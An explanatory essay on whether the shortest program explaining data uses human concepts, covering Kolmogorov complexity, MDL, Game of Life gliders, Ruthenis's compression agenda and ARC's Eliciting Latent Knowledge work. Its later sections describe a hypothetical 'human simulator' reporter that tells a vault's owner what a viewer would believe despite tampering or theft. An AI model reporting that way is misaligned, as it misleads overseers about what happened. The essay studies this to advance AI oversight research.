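# Whether the simplest program explaining observations uses human-like concepts

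## What it means for a program to be simple and to use a concept

Algorithmic information theory measures the simplicity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. It gives a numerical form to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An ideal learner that followed this advice strictly would look for the shortest program that reproduces all its observations, then keep running that program to predict what comes next.

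The simplest program that explains a set of observations would contain variables of some kind, and it matters in practice whether a person could recognise them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The system includes a learned model that predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the footage still shows a diamond in place, so the owner would like to check the model as well as the footage. If that model were the shortest program fitting the system's observations, could a person find a variable in it that represents the diamond?

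The answer turns on what "shortest" means and on what would count as finding something.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, in some fixed general-purpose programming language. A computer stores any sensor record as a string of bits, so the definition covers video as well as text.

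Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits each. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that quotes the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. A program can exploit that imbalance to get down to roughly 7,200 bits, but not much further.

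Most strings, like the coin tosses, can barely be compressed. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show this in *Algorithmic Information Theory* by counting programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a complexity below n − k. With k = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Observations that compress well are therefore rare among all possible observations, and a learner of this kind can make progress only because the world happens to produce them.

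The value of K(x) depends on the programming language, but the values for any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for all x. No program can compute K. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

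We can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that prints x may still be running. For a rich body of data, nobody can therefore produce a program and prove that it is the shortest. People instead argue about the shortest program using upper bounds, which they get by finding a program of a given length, and counting arguments like the one above.

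A variant of the definition, the conditional complexity K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. A photograph and its negative might each take millions of bits to describe alone, but a very short program can produce the negative from the photograph. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) uses conditional complexity to define the information in x about y as K(y) − K(y|x), the number of bits that having x saves in describing y.

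Solomonoff used program length to make predictions. The Solomonoff prior gives every program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next observation, the learner discards every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far, then adds up the weights of the remaining programs separately for each possible next output. If only two programs remained, a 20-bit program that outputs 0 next and a 23-bit program that outputs 1 next, the odds on 0 would be 8 to 1. *Condensation*, an essay on a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, treats the 0s and 1s of codes in general as heads and tails. Read this way, a program's weight is the chance that tosses of a fair coin would produce it.

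This learner predicts with a weighted mixture of programs, and two programs of similar length may describe the world in quite different variables. The shortest program has the largest weight, so it is a reasonable place to start, but the learner's predictions also depend on the others.

### Splitting a description into model and data

A program that prints observations exactly must reproduce all the noise in them. The minimum description length (MDL) principle handles this by splitting the description into two parts, which together are called a two-part code. In Grünwald's basic version, the best hypothesis H is the one that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to describe the data with its help. The first part holds the regularities, and the second holds whatever H leaves unpredicted. When H assigns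 probabilities, the second part takes −log₂ P(D|H) bits, so data that are more probable under H take fewer bits to record.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the trade-off between the two parts in *Real Patterns* (1991) with frames of 900 dots, each showing black and white stripes spoiled by a varying amount of random noise. Copying a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing it as stripes with a list of exceptions takes fewer, as long as there are not too many exceptions. Dennett then imagines one observer, Jones, who sees the stripes and tolerates the noise, and another, Brown, who has found some regularity in the noise and so uses a more complicated pattern that makes fewer errors.

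Suppose Jones's pattern takes 60 bits to state and gets 10% of the dots wrong, while Brown's takes 260 bits and gets 5% wrong. An efficient code for the errors uses about 0.47 bits per dot for Jones's pattern and 0.29 for Brown's.

| Description | Model part | Data part, one frame | Total, one frame | Total, ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-by-dot copy | 0 | 900 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Jones: stripes, 10% errors | 60 | 422 | 482 | 4,281 |
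| Brown: stripes and a rule for the noise, 5% errors | 260 | 258 | 518 | 2,838 |

On a single frame, Jones has the shorter total because Brown's extra rule adds more length than it saves. Brown's total becomes the shorter one after about 1,100 dots and is much shorter by ten frames. The best model under MDL therefore depends on the amount of data. A regularity that counts as noise in a small sample can count as a law in a large one, so a learner with a lot of data can justify a longer model.

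The model part is the natural place to look for concepts. Kolmogorov had a similar idea. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain it, he considered the models whose two-part description of x is no longer than K(x) and took the simplest. Its length measures the "meaningful" information in x, and the rest counts as accidental. But a shortest program does not itself mark which parts describe regularities and which describe accidental details, and in practice someone has to choose how to encode the models. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that encoding a neural network as the model part requires rounding its parameters to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off.

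### The Game of Life

Most disagreements about concepts inside programs are easier to follow in a world whose complete laws fit in a few lines. One such world is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and the columnist Martin Gardner introduced to a wide audience in *Scientific American* in October 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. The whole grid is visible, and nothing about how it changes is random. A cell's next state depends on its current state and its eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise, it is off at the next step.

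A full recording of a grid of 100 by 100 cells over 1,000 steps takes 10 million bits. A shorter description gives only the start state, which takes 10,000 bits at one bit per cell, and the rule. The rule can be written as a table with one bit for each combination of a cell's two possible states and nine possible counts of live neighbours, which makes 18 bits. The instructions that sweep over the grid and repeat take perhaps a few hundred more. This description is about a thousandth as long as the recording. If the start state was set by tossing coins, no program is likely to do much better, because the recording contains the start state and the results of coin tosses can't be compressed.

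A person who watches the recording sees things that no term in the program refers to. The best known is the glider, a shape of five live cells: a row of three, one cell above the right-hand end of the row, and one more diagonally up and to the left of that. If nothing disturbs it, the glider passes through three other arrangements and after four steps returns to its original form, one cell further along the diagonal. It looks like a small creature crawling across the screen. Viewers notice it at once and start using it to make predictions, for example that a glider will hit a particular block in about forty steps.

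The rule has no terms for gliders or motion. Dennett describes an "ontological shift" between seeing the grid as cells and seeing it as gliders. An ontology here is the set of variables a model uses to describe the world. The ontology of cells contains only fixed locations that switch on and off, while the ontology of gliders contains objects that persist, travel, collide and can be destroyed, as when a glider meets an "eater", another of the grid's regular shapes. Predicting with gliders takes much less effort than predicting cell by cell, but the predictions need words like "usually", because stray debris can break a glider.

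A single system can support several ontologies, each built on the one below. Conway's rule allows patterns that work as general-purpose computers, and Dennett imagines one of about 10 trillion cells that plays chess against itself. Someone who knew what the pattern was could predict its future by thinking about gliders, symbols on a computer's tape, or good chess moves. The cells would follow the same 18-bit table whichever of these the person used.

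### Three senses of using a concept

The question of whether the short program for the recording uses the concept "glider" could mean at least three things, and the answers differ.

A concept is *explicit* in a program if it matches a separable part of the program. For a recording with a coin-tossed start, "glider" is not explicit, because a reader would find only cells and counts in the program. It might be explicit if the opening grid instead contained 200 gliders and nothing else. An efficient list of the live cells in that grid takes about 4,700 bits. A glider has sixteen possible arrangements (four phases in each of four directions). Storing them all once as 3-by-3 patterns takes 144 bits, and giving each glider's position and arrangement takes about 18 bits more, for a total of about 3,700 bits. The shortest program for this recording could well contain a table of gliders, which a reader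 could find and label. Even then, the part of the program that runs the grid forward would not use the table.

A concept is *recoverable* if it has no part of its own in the program but a short function, called the translator, computes its value from the program's internal state. Gliders are recoverable in all of these recordings. Their translator is the table of sixteen arrangements with a loop that scans the grid for them. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example for the diamond. A predictive model might have one variable for each position in space, recording what is there, and no variable for the diamond's location. A person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator searches the positions for the diamond and checks which of the person's options covers that spot.

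The definition requires the translator to be short because, with no limit on its length, any concept whose value the state determines would count as recoverable, however complicated the computation. The translator must also be a single function that gives the right answer for every state the program might be in. Low conditional complexity of the answer given one state is not enough, because the answer might be "three gliders", and a very short program can print "three" without examining the state.

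A concept is *learnable* if people lack it today but could come to understand it by study. "Glider" was once such a concept. Nobody had the idea until 1969, when Richard Guy noticed the first one while Conway's group was following the growth of another pattern. Brown's regularity in the noise would be learnable for Jones. Christiano and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which an AI forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. A patient student might or might not be able to learn such principles.

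An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's variables do not correspond simply to human concepts. The cell-by-cell program and the glider-watching viewer differ in ontology, but a translator between them needs only a few hundred bits, so the mismatch is mild at worst. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that models the world as atoms. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, where the model's variables are neither a finer nor a coarser version of the human ones and may not look like abstractions to a person at all.

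Disputes about compression and concepts often switch between the three senses. One person concludes that short programs don't use human concepts, because the program for the Game of Life contains no gliders. Another concludes that they do, because anyone who runs the program can see gliders on the grid. Both observations are correct, but the first is about explicit concepts and the second is about recoverable ones. The owner of the diamond could accept a merely recoverable "diamond", provided that someone can find the translator. A "diamond" that is only learnable in some unfamiliar form, after years of study, would be much less useful.

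There are three broad positions on this question. Optimists about compression expect the shortest program for a rich set of observations to contain human concepts, or at least to make them easy to extract. Christiano and colleagues think the most accurate model might be enormous, or might use variables with no simple human counterpart. *Condensation* argues that shortness alone does not settle the question, because the shortest program could be "an incomprehensible mess", and that meaningful parts appear when a description has to be both short and useful for easily answering many different questions.

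## The case that compression leads to concepts people can read

*Research Agenda* (2025), the opening essay of Thane Ruthenis's series *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, sets out the optimistic position in detail. Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, proposes compressing a large and varied body of data as far as possible to produce a model of the world that people could read. Reading it would be like finding one's way around a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is a lot of work, but of a kind people know how to do. The plan depends on the claim that a very short description of the world would also be well organised.

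### The argument in steps

The steps of the argument support different senses of using a concept, so it helps to take them one at a time.

1. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand organisms, economies and large programs. They manage this by chunking: they break a thing into parts, understand each part, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts. Chunking also works downwards. Someone who wonders how a foreign crisis will affect a friend's job can think about the economy, then the friend's employer, then the job, and ignore every other company. Ruthenis concludes that people can model the world in "locally simple" steps, each of them simple given the steps before it, and that this is a fact about the world and not just about people. If so, a chain of short definitions leads from low-level details up to human concepts, which makes those concepts recoverable.

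2. A high-level variable holds information that many low-level variables share. The sales of two hundred shops all carry some information about the state of the economy, and once you know that state, one shop's sales tell you much less about another's. This again supports recoverable concepts, since anyone with the sales figures could estimate the state of the economy from them. It does not yet settle how a program would store that state.

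3. An encoding that stores shared information once is shorter than an encoding that repeats it, and it is also better organised. Programmers know the rule as "don't repeat yourself". Here the argument begins to support explicit concepts, because the shared information now has a place of its own in the description.

4. A strong enough compressor, given enough varied data, would find these savings. Ruthenis's example is the Pile, a large public collection of text. Anyone who wanted to fit it into the least possible disk space would have to exploit the abstract regularities in it, and so would have to discover them. The output would then contain explicit variables of some kind. They would match human concepts only where people chunk the world along the same lines.

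5. A person could read the output, provided that the compressor writes in a language people already know, such as Python, and defines any new vocabulary in simple stages. The reader would pick a term, trace its definition back to familiar ones, and work forward again from there. This supports only learnable concepts, because many of the terms might be new to everyone.

Ruthenis expects the shortest program to be made of separable pieces, some of which people would recognise and the rest of which they could learn. The program's structure would have to be natural enough for people to untangle, but it would not have to match human concepts.

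### How much shared information saves

The third step rests on a standard result in information theory. The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the average number of bits that an efficient code needs to record it. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing the other. Recording two variables together takes

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y)

bits, which is less than H(X) + H(Y) whenever the two share any information. Two separate descriptions would count the shared part twice.

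Suppose every photograph in a collection shows two animals of the same species, and 32 species are equally common. Naming the species takes 5 bits, and describing one animal's size, posture and markings takes another 20. Two separate descriptions take 50 bits, while a joint description that names the species once takes 45. With a hundred animals of one species in each photograph, the totals are 2,500 bits and 2,005. The saving grows with the number of animals, but the program needs to define "species" only once, so with enough data the concept saves far more bits than its definition takes.

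Real variables overlap in more complicated ways, and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* gives a procedure for separating the overlaps. For every subset of the variables, the procedure collects the information that all its members share. If a larger group also shares some of that information, the procedure keeps it only with the larger group. It then deletes any empty collections. The remaining collections form a hierarchy, with widely shared information at the top and information specific to single variables at the bottom.

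One of Ruthenis's examples is a photograph of two dogs, a sculpture of a dog, two other sculptures and a background. The table gives a simplified version with invented sizes, in which all three dogs are the same breed.

| Information | Size in bits | Parts of the photograph that carry it | Cost if every part repeats it | Cost if stored once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 10 | All six | 60 | 10 |
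| Breed of dog | 20 | Two dogs and the dog sculpture | 60 | 20 |
| Style of sculpture | 15 | Three sculptures | 45 | 15 |
| Individual details | 100 for each part | One each | 600 | 600 |
| Total | | | 765 | 645 |

The shorter description has separate entries for lighting, breed and style, all of which a person would recognise. Someone could change only the lighting entry and regenerate the whole picture in the new light, which Ruthenis calls an abstract edit. Being able to change a variable on its own and get the expected result is good evidence that the description represents the concept explicitly.

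The stored pieces are not always complete concepts, though. In another of Ruthenis's examples, a toy shop's catalogue, the top entry in the hierarchy describes what all products have in common, and the entry below it describes only what makes a product a toy. The lower entry may mean nothing alone, because it is a correction to the one above. The program therefore contains the ingredients of "toy" rather than the concept itself, but a very short translator can recover the concept by combining the two entries.

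Ruthenis applies the same reasoning to the history of the universe in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4*. If simple laws govern chemistry, evolution or markets, a description could state the high-level history first and then add corrections for the details. The high-level laws can have exceptions, such as when a government falls or a planet's orbit changes, and each exception only adds some bits to the description. One commenter objected that simple physical laws and a starting state would already generate the whole history, as they do in the Game of Life.

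### Concepts that the shortest description leaves out

The procedure relies on variables overlapping. But a group of variables can also carry information that none of them carries alone, which information theorists call *synergistic* information. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, neither result alone provides any information about whether they match, but the two together determine it. Recording the two tosses takes 2 bits. Adding a variable for whether they match takes a third bit, which is redundant because the tosses already determine its value.

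The best-organised model is then no longer the shortest one. Ruthenis accepts this and calls it "kind of very majorly inconvenient". This is a serious problem for the argument, because many ordinary concepts are like this. You can't tell from any single cell in a large grid what shape a cluster of lit cells makes. Whether Newton's laws describe a system well depends on many particles at once. Ruthenis puts "dog" in this category too, since nobody could tell from one atom that it belonged to a dog.

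A shortest program will store such a variable only if doing so saves bits elsewhere. If the two coins matched 90% of the time, for example, recording the first toss and whether the second matched it would take about 1 + 0.47 = 1.47 bits instead of 2, so storing "same or different" would save bits. Similarly, the table of glider shapes shortened the program for the grid that started with 200 gliders, but it would lengthen the program for the grid that started from coin tosses. Shortness therefore favours an explicit concept when the concept captures a regularity that the rest of the program has missed. Otherwise, the concept may at best be recoverable.

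Ruthenis suggests a way to avoid counting the same information twice, but warns that the idea may be confused. The suggestion is that the laws a learner infers are themselves data to compress, so variables like "this is a Newtonian system" might belong to a description of those laws. A commenter suggested letting the model compute "same or different" from the two tosses instead of recording it. That removes the third bit, but the instruction to compute it still takes up space, and a shortest program would drop the instruction if nothing else used the result.

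### Whether people can read their own models

Ruthenis starts by arguing that rich models of the world can be readable, because people have such models and can read them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disputed this in the comments on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. Shah argued that if people could read their own models, they should find it fairly easy to do with the left hand what they do with the right, and easy to paint what they see, yet painting takes years to learn. Native speakers spot ungrammatical sentences at once, but someone usually has to teach them the rules. Shah allowed that a few people might be able to read their own abstract thinking, but thought the claim false in the great majority of domains, at least for people who are good at what they do.

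Ruthenis replied that Shah was focusing on details and missing the larger point. "Cat", "tree" and "grammar" are variables that people can call to mind and reason with. People cannot break most of them down into basic operations, and they have to reverse-engineer their own instincts, but their conscious knowledge still includes all of science and technology. People would learn a great deal from an outside model that they understood as well as their own.

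Part of this disagreement is about what counts as reading. A native speaker can report that a sentence is wrong without being able to explain how she knows, so she can read the variable's value without knowing its definition. Ruthenis would accept access to values alone if necessary, but expects a compressed model to be readable at every level. Values alone might not be enough for the owner of the diamond. She could see that a variable had the value "diamond present", but without its definition she couldn't work out what value it would have after a thief had tampered with the camera.

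Shah also answered the point about science, and this seems the most damaging of the objections. Science is a collective effort, so it can only accumulate thinking that people can explain to one another. Individual discoveries often depend on things the discoverer can't explain, such as a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. The readability of science therefore shows that some knowledge comes in locally simple steps. It's weak evidence that all the knowledge needed for good predictions does, because knowledge that didn't come in such steps wouldn't have reached the textbooks.

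Shah then made a wild guess, "with huge uncertainty", about how much usefulness a model would lose by being readable. If people understood a model extracted from a future GPT-10 about as well as they understand their own, Shah guessed that it would be about as useful as GPT-6, four generations earlier. The guess isn't based on any measurement or calculation, and because it concerns usefulness, even a correct guess wouldn't show how many of the bits in a shortest program are readable. But it does show where the two disagree. Shah agreed that a readable model would contain a lot of new knowledge, but doubted that it could compete with systems that don't have to be readable.

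Another commenter pointed out that splitting a thing into simple parts doesn't make the whole simple, since even tiny programs can behave in very complex ways. For example, a person can learn the rule of the Game of Life in a minute without suspecting that gliders exist. Even if every definition in a program is simple on its own, a reader may still be unable to predict what the program will do.

Ruthenis is less worried about the model's size. He points out that Wikipedia is far too big for anyone to hold in mind, yet people use it easily because they look up one article at a time. This is a fair answer to the objection that a powerful model would have to be long, but it assumes that the model is divided into something like articles. The example of the coins shows that the shortest description need not be divided this way.

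The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different difficulty, which is how to choose which concepts to learn. There are endless things to study, and he thinks that only an agent that wants something has a reason to study one over another. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts, for example, could look for mathematical theorems in the wrinkles or test whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. Ruthenis answered that people could steer the compressor by choosing its data. They could also leave many concepts unbuilt until somebody needs them, just as people don't need a ready-made concept of "a triangular lightbulb" because they can imagine one at once from its parts.

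Choosing the data gives people some control over what the program describes, but the compressor would still include any detail that shortened the total encoding. If the data included enough footage of laundry, this could include a long theory of wrinkles. People form concepts partly because of what they care about, whereas the program is selected for shortness. Its variables could therefore differ from the ones people use, even if they were all natural and easy to learn.

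### Whether anyone could build the compressor

Cole Wyeth, who works on algorithmic information theory, doubted that the plan was achievable, writing that it seemed to need a revolution in *program induction*, the automated search for programs that fit given data, or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis replied that almost any technical project sounds impossible when viewed from the wrong field. For example, travelling at 120 km/h might have looked like a horse-breeding problem before the car. Ruthenis added that geometry problems that lead to complicated systems of equations can have short solutions by other methods.

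Wyeth was not convinced. Each of those cases involved a radically different approach, and Wyeth could not see one here. Researchers in program induction already use neural networks, and cognitive scientists among them have proposed hierarchical representations for decades. Wyeth took theoretical work on natural abstractions to suggest only that a readable model might be possible in principle. Ruthenis welcomed the challenge but chose to answer it privately, so the public exchange has no reply to the main point.

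The agenda's description of its remaining work partly supports Wyeth's doubts. The procedure for sorting shared information considers every subset of the variables, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ subsets, so any practical version would need shortcuts. The procedure also assumes that somebody has already picked out the right variables. This is hard for something like a glider, which moves, so no fixed set of cells corresponds to it. A system needs many examples of gliders to learn the concept "glider", but it has to recognise gliders to collect those examples. Ruthenis considers the theory of sorting information well developed, but the problem of recognising a known pattern in a new form still lacks a formal statement, and Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to assemble the examples.

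Wyeth's objection is about finding the shortest program, which could be full of readable concepts even if no one ever found it. But the objection does weaken the optimistic position's hope of support from a working compressor. A compressor that produced readable models of complicated data would be much better evidence than an argument from chunking, and Ruthenis hoped in 2025 to reach a practical system in three to five years.

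The project continued to attract support in 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant of $50,000. The agenda also allowed that AI systems that excelled at mathematics might finish the theory very quickly once it was formal enough. Language models have since contributed a major result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* calls that result "conceptually stale" and argues that language models appear inept at conceptually novel work. If that is right, they might help with sorting shared information, where the theory is furthest along, but could do little about recognising patterns or assembling examples until people had worked out how to define those problems. If language models can do conceptually novel work, someone may be able to test the compression argument on real data fairly soon.

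## The case that the best model may discard human concepts

Ruthenis expects a strong compressor to arrive at variables that people could learn to read. Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the model that predicts best has no variable for a diamond, and that any translator that recovered one would be extremely long. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's December 2021 announcement of their work, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

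### The predictor and the reporter

The AI system that guards the vault includes a predictor, which learns to forecast the camera's footage, and a reporter, which learns to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner trains the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hopes it will also answer correctly when a plan is too complicated for anyone to follow.

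Two very different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases, because in those cases a person watching the footage would believe the truth. One is the translator, which finds the diamond in the predictor's state. The other is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and reports that. If someone steals the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would report that it is safe.

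To make the problem precise enough to argue about, the authors suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows, with a rule that gives the probability of each node's values once the values of the nodes pointing to it are known. The person's net has nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". The authors expect real AI systems to be much messier, but they think a training method that fails even in a simple case can't be relied on.

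### How the familiar variables could disappear

One remedy is to teach people more. If the people who label the training cases understood everything the predictor has learned, simulating them would do no harm. Christiano and colleagues consider a generous version of this remedy, in which AI assistants help people with "doing science", their phrase for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They assume the assistants are capable and honest.

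The paper's counterexample is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent trains neural networks by making many small adjustments that each reduce the network's errors. It makes whatever changes improve the predictions, whereas people doing science change their model only in ways they understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computing. The paper gives the example of a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computing.

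The resources required matter because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a *competitive* solution, one that needs only a little more computation than training the same AI without it. If the safe version needed many times more, somebody would have a strong incentive to build the unsafe one. Without this requirement the counterexample would be much weaker, since people could keep studying until they caught up with the predictor. The claim is therefore that people might be able to learn the predictor's concepts but would need too many resources to do so. ARC calls even this claim only superficially plausible, and allows that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

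Perhaps people could adopt the models that gradient descent finds, since it is so good at finding them. A speculative proposal called *imitative generalization* would search through possible changes to a person's Bayes net for the one that lets the person predict best, with a penalty for changes the person considers improbable. This is close to a two-part code. The penalty, whose size depends on the person's own expectations, corresponds to the model part, and the prediction errors correspond to the data part. The hope is that the search would add, say, an account of transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" in place.

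However, nothing in the search requires the model to keep those nodes. In the worst case, the authors write, the best Bayes net "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes". Or it might keep the nodes but change what they mean, which would be at least as bad because people might not notice.

The penalty for improbable changes would not prevent this if there were enough data. Suppose a net without the familiar nodes takes a million more bits to describe, given how improbable the person considers the changes, but saves 10 bits on every hour of footage. Its total is shorter after more than 100,000 hours, just as Brown's complicated pattern overtook Jones's stripes after enough dots. An atomic model of the vault could plausibly save that much, because treating things as solid objects is an approximation that sometimes fails.

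A concept that has no node of its own in the best model may still be recoverable from it. The paper compares the situation to receiving, from aliens who simulate our universe, the code of the simulation and a program that renders it as video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code by science, but with the code in hand they could watch it run, and they might find the part that corresponds to everyday objects in a few years. Once they had found the right correspondence, it might be obvious that it was right. The argument so far shows only that "diamond" may not be explicit in the best model. Whether it could be recovered depends on how the model's variables differ from human ones.

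### Three kinds of mismatch

In the first kind, the AI's variables describe the physical world at a lower level than people's do, such as atoms rather than solid objects. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this kind very likely, and they think it would be one of the easier kinds to deal with. Scientists are good at tracing how new structures give rise to old ones, so science might well do better than gradient descent here, and the right translator should be relatively easy to identify.

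In the second kind, by contrast, the model skips details that a translator would have to recover, as with the AI that forecasts society without referring to individuals. Recovering them should be possible in principle, since a good forecaster ought to predict what individuals will say. But what people say is itself an observation, and a reporter that inferred people's beliefs from their predicted speech would do much the same thing as the human simulator.

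The authors worry most, by a wide margin, about messy mismatches. They guess, for example, that rules about how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or that the model might reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures important regularities but has no hierarchy. Ruthenis's argument depends on a hierarchy in which widely shared information ends up in one place near the top. The authors' evidence in 2021 was that people could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but could not recognise many others. This could also happen if the models used familiar concepts that nobody had yet located. The authors say they find the optimistic stories plausible too.

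John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, describes a more extreme case in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, where human concepts can't be faithfully translated into the AI's ontology at all. Wentworth presents this as an oversimplified story about a world in which different minds don't converge on the same abstractions. Christiano and colleagues don't need to assume this. A predictor that gets the footage right must carry some information about any theft that affects the footage. But if the diamond were swapped for a fake that no sensor could ever detect, the best predictor would have no use for the difference, and no translator could recover it. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and ask only about things whose effects matter to the predictions.

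### Why preferring a short reporter may not help

Even if a translator exists, the owner still has to get training to produce it rather than the simulator. Penalising complexity might help, because training would then favour the shorter of the two. The translator could be shorter because it only has to locate each concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks. If the owner only wants to know about the diamond, the translator has to locate very few concepts.

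The simulator works from the predicted footage, so its length stays the same however large the predictor is. The translator has to deal with the predictor's own variables, so it can get longer as their number grows. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that 1% of the predictor's variables bear on the question, that the translator needs 20 bits for each of those, and that a simulated person takes 50 million bits.

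| Variables in the predictor | Length of the translator | Length of the simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2 million bits | 50 million bits | Translator |
| 100 million | 20 million bits | 50 million bits | Translator |
| 1 billion | 200 million bits | 50 million bits | Simulator |

With these numbers, the simulator becomes the shorter reporter once the predictor has more than 250 million variables. The comparison also suggests that a search favoring short programs won't find a translator longer than a simulated person, even if one exists.

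The weak point is the assumption that every relevant variable needs its own 20 bits. The translator for gliders uses the same small table on a grid of any size, so its length doesn't depend on the number of cells. In ARC's Game of Life appendix, the translator grows because the objects themselves get larger. A predictor with a billion variables of only a few kinds might likewise need only a short translator. The report's example is a predictor that gains more and more layers between its variables and the human ones, first rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields. ARC admits that this isn't particularly realistic and can't go on forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. The growth argument seems strongest for messy models, whose variables may have too little in common for one rule to cover them.

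Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the translator over the simulator. One relies on the translator also carrying information about the predictor, because it relates human concepts to the predictor's variables. The same bits might therefore help to describe both. Suppose that the translator in the last row of the table takes 200 million bits but saves 180 million in the description of the predictor. It then adds a net 20 million bits, which is fewer than the simulator adds.

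But a predictor whose full description takes 30 million bits can't yield a saving of 180 million. A predictor can be that short and still have a billion variables if the same few laws govern all of them, and a search for the shortest program would favour such a predictor. The remedy is therefore least effective for the most compressed predictors. However, a good predictor also has to describe how things start out, including everything it knows about human psychology, which limits how short it can be. The authors doubted that this would solve the problem but did not consider the matter settled.

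A second idea is to describe the translator indirectly. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, people don't have to list the arrangements of quarks that count as diamond. They could state a few facts, such as that diamond is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and have a search find the function of the predictor's state that fits them. Those facts take the same number of bits however large the predictor is, so the translator's description needn't grow, as long as the search time doesn't count.

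A simulated person also believes that diamond is rare and hard, so the simulator also fits the facts. The description has to rule out the simulator, and the authors did not know whether any simple description could. If one can, the growth argument fails for programs with unlimited running time. If none can, the concept of a diamond may depend on the predictor's details in a way that no short description can capture.

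### How likely the worst case is

ARC rejects a training method if it would fail in any plausible case, however unlikely, so the report doesn't estimate the chance that the best model would discard familiar concepts. It does give Christiano's estimate of perhaps 50% that the worst-case problem has a solution, and it leaves open whether mismatched ontologies made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. These numbers are compatible with almost any view about what the shortest program contains.

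*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that everyday perceptual concepts such as "dog", "person" and "this diamond" are unlikely to become alien as AI systems improve, but that concepts from physics and mathematics probably will, as will concepts invented for a special purpose, like the pawn in chess. People today think about fundamental physics differently from the ancient Greeks, but have much the same idea of a dog. However, the essay starts from a system that has already learned to pick out dogs and asks whether a more advanced one would do it differently, while Christiano and colleagues ask whether the best predictor would need to pick them out at all.

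It is also unclear what a correct translation would be. The authors admit they have no precise way to specify the translating functions, or even to say why such functions should exist. They imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu answering people who blame miasma. The AI should tell them that miasma was present if ten guests catch flu at a party, but not if a poisoner made the guests ill. The worse a human concept fits the world, the harder it is to say what the right answer would be. *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that nobody could guarantee safe answers to questions that have no true answer. ARC avoids most of this by asking only about clear cases, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

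The outlook is much better if the translation has a simple form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a linear function converts the strengths of the AI's features into the strengths of the human's features. The ambiguity then disappears if the cases that people understand are varied enough. For example, knowing the values of a linear function of 1,000 features on 1,000 linearly independent cases is enough to calculate its value on any other case, so easy cases could determine the answers to hard ones. This assumption is nearly the opposite of ARC's worst case, and only evidence from trained networks can show which is closer to the truth.

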